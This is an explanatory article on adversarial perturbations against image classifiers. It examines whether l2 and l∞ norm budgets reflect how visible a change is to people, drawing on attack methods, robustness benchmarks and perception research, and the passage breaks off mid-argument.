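# Do l2 and l∞ norms measure how visible an adversarial perturbation is?

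## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its size measured?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each category on a fixed list. Its answer is the category with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, usually small, calculated to make that answer wrong. The original picture is called the source image, and the perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the source image.

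Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the altered pictures "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, classified correctly, and altered each one until AlexNet labelled it "ostrich". They described the altered pictures as "visually hard to distinguish" from the originals, and magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible in print.

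The best-known case came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, another image network, changed its label to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the perturbation changed each value by one.

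A change of one level per pixel value can matter because the effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, every change raises the score. The total increase is εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by one level in this way raises the score as much as changing 590 values with positive weights of average size from 0 to 255. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

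### The lp norms

Write x for the source image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, each as a list of n numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image three (red, green and blue). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the lp norm of such a list as

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

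With p = 2, the lp norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The l0 norm counts the entries that changed, and does not really come from the formula.

For example, the perturbation (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0) has an l0 norm of 2, an l∞ norm of 0.2, and an l2 norm of √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22. Reordering its four values doesn't change any of these norms.

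There are two conventions for counting the changes to a colour image. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give 3,072 as the maximum for a 32×32 colour image. Such an image has only 1,024 pixels, so they count each colour value separately.

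One norm puts limits on another but does not fix it:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The l2 norm equals the l∞ norm when only one value changes, and it equals √n times the l∞ norm when all n values change by the same amount. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so √n is 55.43, and two perturbations with the same l∞ norm can have l2 norms that differ by a factor of up to about 55.

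### Two forms of attack

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Szegedy and colleagues wrote it as

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where f is the classifier and l a wrong label that the attacker has picked. (This makes the attack targeted. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.) The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

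Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is NP-hard, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes, and nobody can do it exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Practical attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the smallest norm, so a published minimum is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

The usual workaround is to drop the condition on the label and minimise a weighted sum of the norm and a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on handwritten digits and found that the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, so the attack must search for it every time. Their method fixes the perturbation's l2 norm at each step, then shrinks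 it slightly if the current image fools the classifier and enlarges it if not. Attacking 1,000 photographs took under ten minutes with this method and more than 35 hours with Carlini and Wagner's. In one example, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.7 makes the classifier label a curly-coated retriever a "microwave".

The other form of attack fixes the size in advance. The attacker chooses a norm budget ε and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

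$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here y is the correct label and J is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. Goodfellow and colleagues solved this approximately in a single step, δ = ε·sign(∇J), which moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They called it the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one pulls any value that has strayed too far back to within ε of the source image:

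$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla J(x^{t}, y))\right)$$

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports that many studies use an l∞ budget, which admits the widest range of perturbations for a given ε.

If the smallest successful perturbation of an image has norm d, an ideal budgeted attack on that image succeeds whenever ε is at least d. The norm that a minimum-norm attack returns is a fact about the classifier, or at least an estimate of one. In a budgeted attack, however, a researcher chooses the maximum norm in advance, and nothing in the attack keeps the perturbation well below it. For example, the fast gradient sign method changes every value it can by the full ε, even where a tenth of that would have changed the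 classifier's answer.

### Standard and adversarially trained models

Budgeted attacks also supply the main defence. A standard model learns from ordinary images only. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

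The inner maximum is the attack, with L as the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the network's parameters θ, except that the network learns from the attacked images. In practice, the researchers run PGD against the current network on each batch of training images, update the network on the results, and repeat. The resulting adversarially trained model resists perturbations within the budget used in training, but not necessarily larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply against perturbations slightly larger than that.

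In 2017, their standard model correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten categories. Their adversarially trained model correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for such models. By the paper's 2021 revision, the best entry against l2 attacks scored 95.74% on ordinary images and 82.32% under attack, compared with 94.78% and 0% for a standard model. Scores under attack have risen since.

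The leaderboard's budgets are fairly typical. They are 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. RobustBench still describes l∞ and l2 as the most studied settings.

### Image size and pixel scale

An l2 norm is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the image. If every value in an image of n values changes by the same amount a, the l∞ norm is a and the l2 norm is a√n. The table shows the results for a change of 8 levels in every value.

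| Image | Values (n) | l2 norm, values from 0 to 1 | l2 norm, values from 0 to 255 | Largest possible l2 norm, values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.88 | 224 | 28.00 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 443 | 55.43 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 12.17 | 3,104 | 387.98 |
| 299×299 colour | 268,203 | 16.25 | 4,143 | 517.88 |

If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the l2 norm of the perturbation is seven times as large for a 224×224 image as for a 32×32 one. The l∞ norm is the same for both, because it measures only the largest change to any single value. Croce and colleagues therefore use the same l∞ limit, 4/255, for every ImageNet model, whatever its input size.

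An l2 norm is easier to interpret when converted back into levels. The retriever image misclassified as a microwave was 299×299, and an l2 norm of 0.7 spread evenly over it changes each value by about a third of a level. An 8-bit file can't store fractions of a level, but a stored copy with the same norm could change about 32,000 of the values (12%) by one level each. On a 32×32 image, the same norm would allow a change of more than three levels in every value. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 2.3 levels per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, or half the range from black to white if the attacker applies it all to one value.

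The value of an l2 or l∞ norm also depends on the pixel scale. Some researchers keep pixel values from 0 to 255, and others divide them by 255. Converting from the 0–1 scale to the 0–255 scale multiplies an l2 or l∞ norm by 255 but leaves an l0 norm unchanged. Mądry and colleagues use both scales in one paper. Their ε of 8 for CIFAR-10 is in levels on the 0–255 scale, while their ε of 0.3 for digits is on the 0–1 scale and equals 76.5 levels. It is easy to make mistakes when converting. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) correctly gives its own budget of 38 levels as 0.15, but converts another study's budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to roughly 25, 45 and 67 levels instead of 25.5, 51 and 76.5.

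The perturbation sizes in two of the founding papers are easy to misread. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the panda image with ε = .007, measured after GoogLeNet rescales its inputs. On that scale .007 corresponds to one level, not the 1.8 levels that multiplying by 255 would give. On a plain 0–1 scale, one level is 0.0039. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root mean square, which is the l2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of values in the image. The perturbations in their ostrich pictures average 0.0065 on this measure, which would be an l2 norm of about 2.5 for a 224×224 colour image.

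### Four meanings of "similar"

The l2 and l∞ norms are calculated from pixel values alone, without a viewer's judgment. Whether a small norm corresponds to a small visible change depends on what the viewer is asked, because "similar" is ambiguous, as Sharif and colleagues point out. Researchers in this field use the word in at least four senses, and each needs its own test.

The strictest standard for an invisible perturbation is that a person cannot tell the original image from the perturbed one. In an ABX test, the observer views image A, then image B, then a copy of one of them, called X, and says which one X matches. Somebody who perceives no difference will be right about half the time, so a score near 50% over many trials suggests that the images are indistinguishable under those viewing conditions. An experimenter can also enlarge the perturbation step by step until the observer first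 reports a difference, and the size at that point is called the just noticeable difference.

A person may also notice the change but rate the damage as slight. To measure this, an experimenter shows many people the source image and the altered one, tells them which is which, and asks them to grade the damage, typically on a five-point scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The experimenter then averages the grades.

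A change is label-preserving if a person gives both images the same label. Sharif and colleagues doubted that asking people directly how similar two images are would be useful, so they had one group label the source images and other groups label altered versions. Each participant labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. Two images are certainly dissimilar if the groups label them differently, and probably similar if the groups agree. The groups need to be separate because someone who has just seen a clean image of a horse will find the horse in the altered version.

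Finally, the altered image may look natural when seen alone, with no source image for comparison. To test this, an experimenter mixes untouched and altered pictures, shows them one at a time, asks people whether each has been tampered with, and checks whether they flag the altered ones more often. Sharif and colleagues give the example of an airport officer who looks out for travellers in disguise and has nothing to compare their faces with.

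If people cannot tell a perturbed image from its source, the perturbed image also keeps the source's label, and it looks natural if the source did. But an image can look natural and keep its label while still differing visibly from its source. For example, an observer who flicks between a photograph and a copy shifted two pixels to the left will notice the shift. Heavy grain leaves a dog recognisable, but viewers would rate the image quality as poor, and a careful retoucher can turn a 3 into a natural-looking 8.

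Researchers have set these budgets by different criteria. Goodfellow and colleagues call the panda's perturbation "imperceptibly small", meaning that people can't tell the perturbed image from the original. For handwritten digits, they allow ε = .25, a quarter of the full range, because people can still read the digits and so the labels don't change. Croce and colleagues likewise rely on thresholds under which the true label should stay the same. A budget chosen to preserve the label can still allow changes that every viewer sees at once.

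Two other similarity measures often appear alongside the norms. SSIM (structural similarity) is a score, at most 1, that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in two images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) uses the internal activations of a neural network to compute a distance between two images.

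## Why are the l2 and l∞ norms used?

Researchers give two main reasons for limiting perturbations by a norm, often without distinguishing them. The first is that a small norm keeps the perturbation invisible. The second is that it keeps the image's correct label the same, so researchers can score a classifier on altered images without asking people to relabel them. Szegedy and colleagues gave both reasons in one paragraph of their 2013 paper. They called their perturbations "imperceptible" and expected a good network to withstand them because a small perturbation "cannot change the object category".

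These reasons lead to opposite choices of the budget ε. A researcher who wants invisible perturbations should keep ε small enough that viewers don't notice the change. One who only needs the labels to stay correct can allow visible changes, and should make ε as large as possible within that limit, because a larger budget tests the classifier on more images.

### The norm as a stand-in for invisibility

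The first argument for l∞ was more about the precision of cameras and image files than about human vision. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an 8-bit image file cannot record changes smaller than one level, and that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation in which every change is that small. This condition limits the l∞ norm, but the argument covers only perturbations below one level. The panda's perturbation, at one level, is already at that limit, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight levels.

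Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called l∞ a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". They pointed out that the number of changed pixels also matters to a human observer. Changing one corner pixel by ε gives the same l∞ norm as changing every pixel by ε, though the two changes don't look equally large.

Carlini and Wagner explicitly linked the norms to human vision, citing earlier work suggesting that lp norms are "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance". Later in the same paper they added that no metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly, declined to say which norm was best, and left the search for a better measure to future work. Their practical reason for using l0, l2 and l∞ was that most earlier papers had used one of the three. In their most extreme result, they fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing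 only the lowest bit of each pixel. The approximation hardly mattered there because nobody could see a change of one level, but it matters much more for the larger perturbations that researchers allow when testing defences.

Many later papers used the norm without the caveat. Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used a pixel norm. By their count, none of the 27 had evidence that the norm matches human perception. Of these, 20% assumed that it does, 50% used the norm because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Sen and colleagues' own experiment gave evidence against the assumption. The norm was still "canonically used as a surrogate for human perception" in 2021, according to *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues).

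### The norm as a way to label new images

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture with written notes, describes the wish for small, imperceptible perturbations as "a common misconception". His concern is the shortage of labelled images. People have labelled every image in a test set, but an attacker can submit any image, and a researcher needs correct labels to score the classifier on images outside the test set. Hiring people to label each attack image is slow and expensive.

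An easy way to label an altered image is to copy the label of a nearby one. If the source image shows a cat and the altered image lies within ε of it, the researcher counts the altered image as a cat. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training in 2014 as learning from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Goodfellow says researchers would ideally test classifiers on every possible image, and they stay near the labelled ones only because they have no labels for the rest. A good model of human perceptual distance is a goal only if it helps to label more images or to describe a real attack.

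For this purpose, a norm works well if changes that keep an image's label have smaller norms than changes that alter the label. Goodfellow checked this on MNIST, the standard collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each of four norms, he found the closest pair of digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. He then added random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4, and the digit was still easy to read. The l1 norm in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels.

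| Pair of images | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7 (closest in l0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9 (closest in l1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest in l2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest in l∞) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In l2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 from its source, while the closest 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart. Any l2 budget large enough to include the noisy 4 therefore also includes a real 9, which the copying rule would label "4". In l∞, the noisy 4 is 0.3 from its source, and no two digits of different classes are closer than 0.76. An l∞ budget between 0.3 and 0.76 therefore includes the noisy 4 but no real digit of another class.

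The difference comes from how the l2 norm adds up changes. If k pixels flip from black to white, the l2 norm is √k. If all n pixels change by a typical (root-mean-square) amount a, it is a√n. Eight flipped pixels give √8, or 2.83, which happens to equal the distance between the closest 4 and 9. The noise changes each of 784 pixels by about 0.17, so its l2 norm is about 0.17 × √784, or 4.8, the same as flipping 23 pixels. An attacker with an l2 limit of 4.8 can therefore leave most of the image alone and draw a short stroke that closes the top of the 4. An l∞ limit of 0.3 rules this out because no pixel can change by more than 0.3, even if all the others stay the same, so the attacker can turn black into dark grey but can't fully draw or erase ink.

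Even in l∞, the copied labels start to conflict well before 0.76. An image halfway between the closest 4 and 9 is 0.38 from each, so with a budget of 0.38 or more the rule labels it both "4" and "9". The budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for digits is below that. The table also covers only random noise, so it can't show that every perturbation within 0.3 keeps the label. Goodfellow warns that noise is an unfavourable case for l0 and l1, which can do better in other examples, and says he mainly meant to discourage l2.

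The ordering also depends on the data. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014. Each one roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so its value can change a lot before ink looks like blank paper. With other data, l2 can do better than l∞. Suppose a classifier has to tell a plain grey card from one that is lighter by 0.1 at every pixel. In a 28×28 image, the difference between the cards has an l∞ norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of 2.8. A single faulty pixel, which has nothing to do with the card's shade, can have a norm of 1 in both. The faulty pixel is correctly the smaller change under l2, but under l∞ it is ten times as large as the change of category.

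Goodfellow calls the choice of norm "highly application-specific" and considers l∞ relevant mainly to recognising objects in images. For software, a researcher would want changes to the code that preserve what the program does. Network records must follow certain rules. For example, some flags exist only for TCP connections. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks on network and phishing data broke rules of this kind. A perturbation may therefore have a small norm but produce an input that could never occur.

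### Simple mathematics

The norms are also easy to work with. Close to the source image, a perturbation δ raises the loss by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The perturbations that raise this product most within an l∞ budget and an l2 budget are

$$\delta_{\infty} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_{2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

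If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the perturbation of size ε that most increases the linearized loss is ε sign(g) under the l∞ norm and εg/‖g‖₂ under the l2 norm. These perturbations raise the linearized loss by ε‖g‖₁ and ε‖g‖₂ respectively. The l∞ solution is the fast gradient sign method. Tanay and Griffin preferred l2 because the attack then moves in the direction of the gradient. For a linear classifier, both formulas give the exact worst-case perturbation. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the l∞ formula with ε = 0.25 to a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

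The projection step in PGD is as simple for l2 as for l∞. If the l2 norm of the perturbation δ exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Nobody has a comparable formula for limiting a perturbation to changes that a person can't see.

Norms also allow proofs. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed. A certified method gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two categories, which computes a score s = w·x + b and chooses a category by the sign of s. A perturbation with an l∞ norm of at most ε can't move the score by more than ε‖w‖₁, so the answer is safe whenever

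$$|s| > \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

For an l2 budget, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁. Neural networks need far more complicated calculations, and Croce and colleagues note that the resulting bounds often significantly underestimate robustness. Goodfellow also points out that each certificate holds only for the norm and budget in its proof. Adversarial training has a similar limit. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues withstood months of public l∞ attacks, but other researchers broke it with perturbations bounded in l1.

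### Do norm budgets describe a real attacker?

Many papers on defences present adversarial perturbations as a security threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the norm budget fits hardly any real threat. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may add a perturbation of norm at most ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the perturbed image to be indistinguishable from the original to people, and found none.

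The usual example is an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker who wants crashes can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches must get past automatic copyright filters, but they crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Malware writers can change a program in any way that keeps it working. Someone who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would do better with a disguise that fools both.

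Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier. It would succeed more than twice as often against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues as against their standard one. More recent adversarially trained models also make more errors on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and found that the adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the image set and norm. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much the test set attack matters. He argued that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and that gradient attacks make errors very easy to find.

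To show what a less restricted attacker could do, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels from the ink. The digits stayed legible, but the perturbations were large in every norm and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In a cruder attack, they drew one straight line across the image at a random angle, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

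Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same objection and calls the bounded setting "somewhat contrived". The usual reason for requiring invisibility, that somebody might notice the attack, doesn't apply to a system that checks millions of faces automatically. Nobody is watching, and having a person watch would defeat the system's purpose.

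Goodfellow accepts most of this. In his lecture he says that real attacks will not stay within a norm ball (the set of images within ε of the source), and he compares the norm ball to the fruit fly in biology, a convenient subject for basic research. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to study it even if no attacker exists. A classifier that outperforms people can do no better than random guessing once its inputs are slightly perturbed, so robustness measures progress that ordinary accuracy misses. If every image in the ball really has the source image's label, any other answer is a real error, whatever caused the perturbation. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small lp perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". They add that robust models have proved useful outside security, for example in transfer learning, where a network trained for one task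 serves as the starting point for another.

This is a good defence of using the norm as a test, though the test has achieved less than its inventors hoped. Goodfellow wanted a problem that was easy to score and whose solution would also work on images that nobody can score automatically. By 2018 the best methods trained directly on the benchmark's own measure, and their robustness did not extend beyond the norm ball, an outcome he called disappointing. *Position* (2025), a paper about research on attacks against language models, still describes robustness to small perturbations as a "toy" problem on which progress has been slow. The defence also requires only that the label stay the same, so the norm doesn't have to measure visibility.

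### Current budgets

RobustBench still uses its 2020 budgets, which Croce and colleagues intended to preserve the label, not to hide the perturbation. The table gives the four sets of results that Bunzel analysed in July 2026. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The attack is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four methods.

| Image set | Norm | Budget | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack |
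|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | l∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | l∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Of the 186 models, 166 are in the l∞ categories. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under attack. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 norm more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5, so the higher average in the l2 row does not mean that l2 attacks are easier to resist in general.

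## Why can two changes of equal l2 size look different?

The l2 norm of a perturbation doesn't depend on the order of its values or, because it squares them, on their signs. Shuffling the values across the image, or turning some brightenings into equal darkenings, therefore leaves the norm unchanged but can greatly change how the image looks.

### Three changes with an l2 norm of about 12

We can edit a 224×224 colour photograph, with values from 0 to 1 and a small patch of pure black, in three different ways. The first edit brightens the whole picture by raising each of its 150,528 values by 8/255. The second adds random noise by raising or lowering each value by 8/255 with equal probability. The third turns a 7×7 square inside the black patch white, which changes 147 values (49 pixels) by 1.

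If an edit changes k values by the same amount a, its lp norm is a·k^(1/p). The brightening and the noise therefore each have an l2 norm of (8/255) × √150,528 = 12.17, and the square has an l2 norm of √147 = 12.12.

| Change | Values changed | l1 | l2 | l3 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening by 8/255 | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.17 | 1.67 | 0.031 |
| Random noise of ±8/255 | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.17 | 1.67 | 0.031 |
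| 7×7 square, black to white | 147 | 147 | 12.12 | 5.28 | 1 |

(Clipping at pure black or pure white would lower the first two rows slightly.)

The brightened copy looks like the same photograph in slightly stronger light. The noisy copy has a fine grain, which is easiest to see in plain areas such as sky. The third copy has a white dot that covers 0.1% of the picture and is obvious to anyone who looks at the black patch.

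A higher p penalises concentration. If k equal changes have an l2 norm of c, their lp norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = c\,k^{\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}}$$

For p above 2, the exponent is negative, so the norm grows as the change is concentrated in fewer values. The square's l3 norm is about three times the noise's, and its l∞ norm is 32 times the noise's. For p below 2, the effect reverses, and the noise's l1 norm is 32 times the square's.

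The brightening and the noise have the same lp norm, whatever p is, because they differ only in their signs. If every value changes by 8/255, there are 2^150,528 ways to choose the signs, and for any given p, all the resulting changes have the same lp norm.

### The critique of mean squared error

Engineers working on image compression and transmission knew about this problem long before adversarial attacks on neural networks existed. Their standard measure of damage is the mean squared error (MSE), the squared l2 norm of the change divided by the number of values. On the 0–255 scale, the MSE is 64 for both the brightening and the noise, and 63.5 for the square.

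Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list four assumptions behind using MSE, or any lp norm, to measure how faithful an image looks: the order of the pixels doesn't matter, the signs of the errors don't matter, the relation between the error and the image doesn't matter, and every pixel is equally important. They argue that none of these holds even roughly for human vision, and they built a demonstration against each.

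Two changes of equal l2 size can look different if the signs of their pixel changes differ. In one experiment, researchers made two versions of a photograph, one with a constant added to every pixel and one with the same constant added or subtracted at random. Both versions have an MSE of 400, a change of 20 levels per pixel, but they look very different. The similarity score SSIM is 0.98 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

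To show the effect of pixel order, researchers added noise to a photograph, then rearranged the clean photograph's pixels by brightness and moved the noisy version's pixels in exactly the same way. Each pixel keeps its error, so every lp norm of the difference between the clean and noisy versions stays the same, but the noise looks much stronger after the rearrangement.

To test how the relation between error and image affects visibility, they constructed an error pattern that closely followed one photograph and added it to that photograph and to a different one. The distortion is much more visible in the second photograph. Finally, they spread noise evenly over a portrait, where it looks severe on the face and other smooth areas but negligible in areas with pattern and texture.

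They also altered a photograph of Einstein in six ways, including blur, heavy JPEG compression and a shift in brightness, and adjusted each to an MSE between 306 and 313. The results range from nearly perfect to badly damaged. (Small shifts and rotations had two to three times the error and looked almost undamaged.)

All images at the same l2 distance from a source image form a sphere around it in the space of pixel values. Wang and Bovik added random noise to a source image and then moved along this sphere, once to raise SSIM as far as possible and once to lower it. The two final images are equally far from the source in l2, but one looks much better than the other. The l2 norm measures a perturbation's length, and these two perturbations differ only in direction.

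These demonstrations rely on readers judging the images by eye, and their errors are around 16 to 20 levels, well above the usual adversarial budget of eight. *Modeling of human perception for near-threshold local distortion in natural images* notes that researchers have paid far less attention to distortions that people can only just see than to obvious ones. Researchers need measured detection thresholds to show that l2 also fails near the limit of visibility.

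### What human vision weighs

How easily people see a pattern depends in large part on its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in each degree of the visual field. (A little finger at arm's length is about one degree wide.) People see faint stripes best at a few cycles per degree and are less sensitive to finer stripes and very broad ones. Vision scientists call this relationship between sensitivity and spatial frequency the contrast sensitivity function.

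The l2 norm has no such curve because it gives every frequency the same weight. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and Wang and Bovik point out that it preserves the sum of squares, so one can compute the l2 norm from the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. The uniform brightening is all at frequency zero, and the eye largely adapts to overall light levels. The random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, including those that people see best.

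Frequency in the eye also depends on viewing distance. Suppose the 224-pixel image fills ten degrees of the visual field. The finest stripes it can hold, alternating light and dark columns, have 11 cycles per degree. From twice as far away, the same stripes have about 22 cycles per degree and are much harder to see, although the norm is the same.

The noise on the portrait illustrates masking, in which one pattern makes a similar pattern nearby harder to see. Texture hides noise well because it already contains many rapid changes in brightness, which smooth areas lack.

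Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, used masking to hide adversarial perturbations. They first added the same amount of noise to a photograph in two ways. The noise had a typical size of about 27 levels, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. It made the photograph obviously grainy when it was spread at random, but was hard to notice when it followed the photograph's features.

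Their attack sorts pixels into smooth areas, edges and textures. A filter measures how strongly the brightness around each pixel varies in some direction. A pixel with a weak response counts as smooth. One with a strong response counts as texture if many of its neighbours also have strong responses, and as an edge if few do. Each class gets its own weight, and the attack minimises the weighted sum of squared changes instead of the plain sum.

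Quan and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a common image network, with attacks that used only the network's outputs. After 12,000 queries, a weighted attack and the corresponding l2 attack had added almost the same amount of noise, but average SSIM was 0.83 for the weighted attack and 0.66 for the l2 attack. SSIM is itself a formula, so this is indirect evidence about what people would see.

An edge that is already in the picture can hide some noise, and Quan and colleagues treat people as less sensitive there than in smooth areas. A perturbation that creates a new edge in a plain area, such as the outline of the white square, has no existing edge to hide it.

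How visible a change is also depends on its colour, but the l2 norm gives the red, green and blue channels equal weight. The sRGB standard, which most image files follow, computes brightness as about 21% red, 72% green and 7% blue light, so the same change in the amount of light affects brightness about ten times as much in green as in blue. People also see fine patterns of colour less well than fine patterns of brightness, which is why JPEG files often store colour at a lower resolution.

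Finally, sharp vision covers only a degree or two around the point of gaze, so people don't inspect a whole picture at once. A viewer looking at a face may miss a small mark in a corner but notice the same mark on the cheek. Where people look depends on their task as well as on the image, so no fixed set of pixel weights can fully account for this effect.

### A local model of visibility

For small perturbations, one formula can express most of these effects. Suppose the visual system converts an image x into a list of responses f(x), each with some random noise. An observer can distinguish x + δ from x only if the responses differ by enough to stand out from that noise. For a small δ the difference is approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. Each entry of J is the rate at which one response changes with one pixel value. The squared length of the difference is

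$$\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \delta^{T} M(x)\,\delta, \qquad M(x) = J^{T}J$$

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's sensitivity to a distortion as the square root of this quantity. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every response, M is the Fisher information matrix, which statisticians use to measure how precisely they can estimate an unknown value from noisy data.

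If f returns the pixel values, M is the identity matrix for every image and the formula reduces to the sum of squares. The l2 norm would therefore be the right measure for an observer who compared raw pixel values, with equal noise on each.

A case with two neighbouring pixels shows what other matrices add. Let

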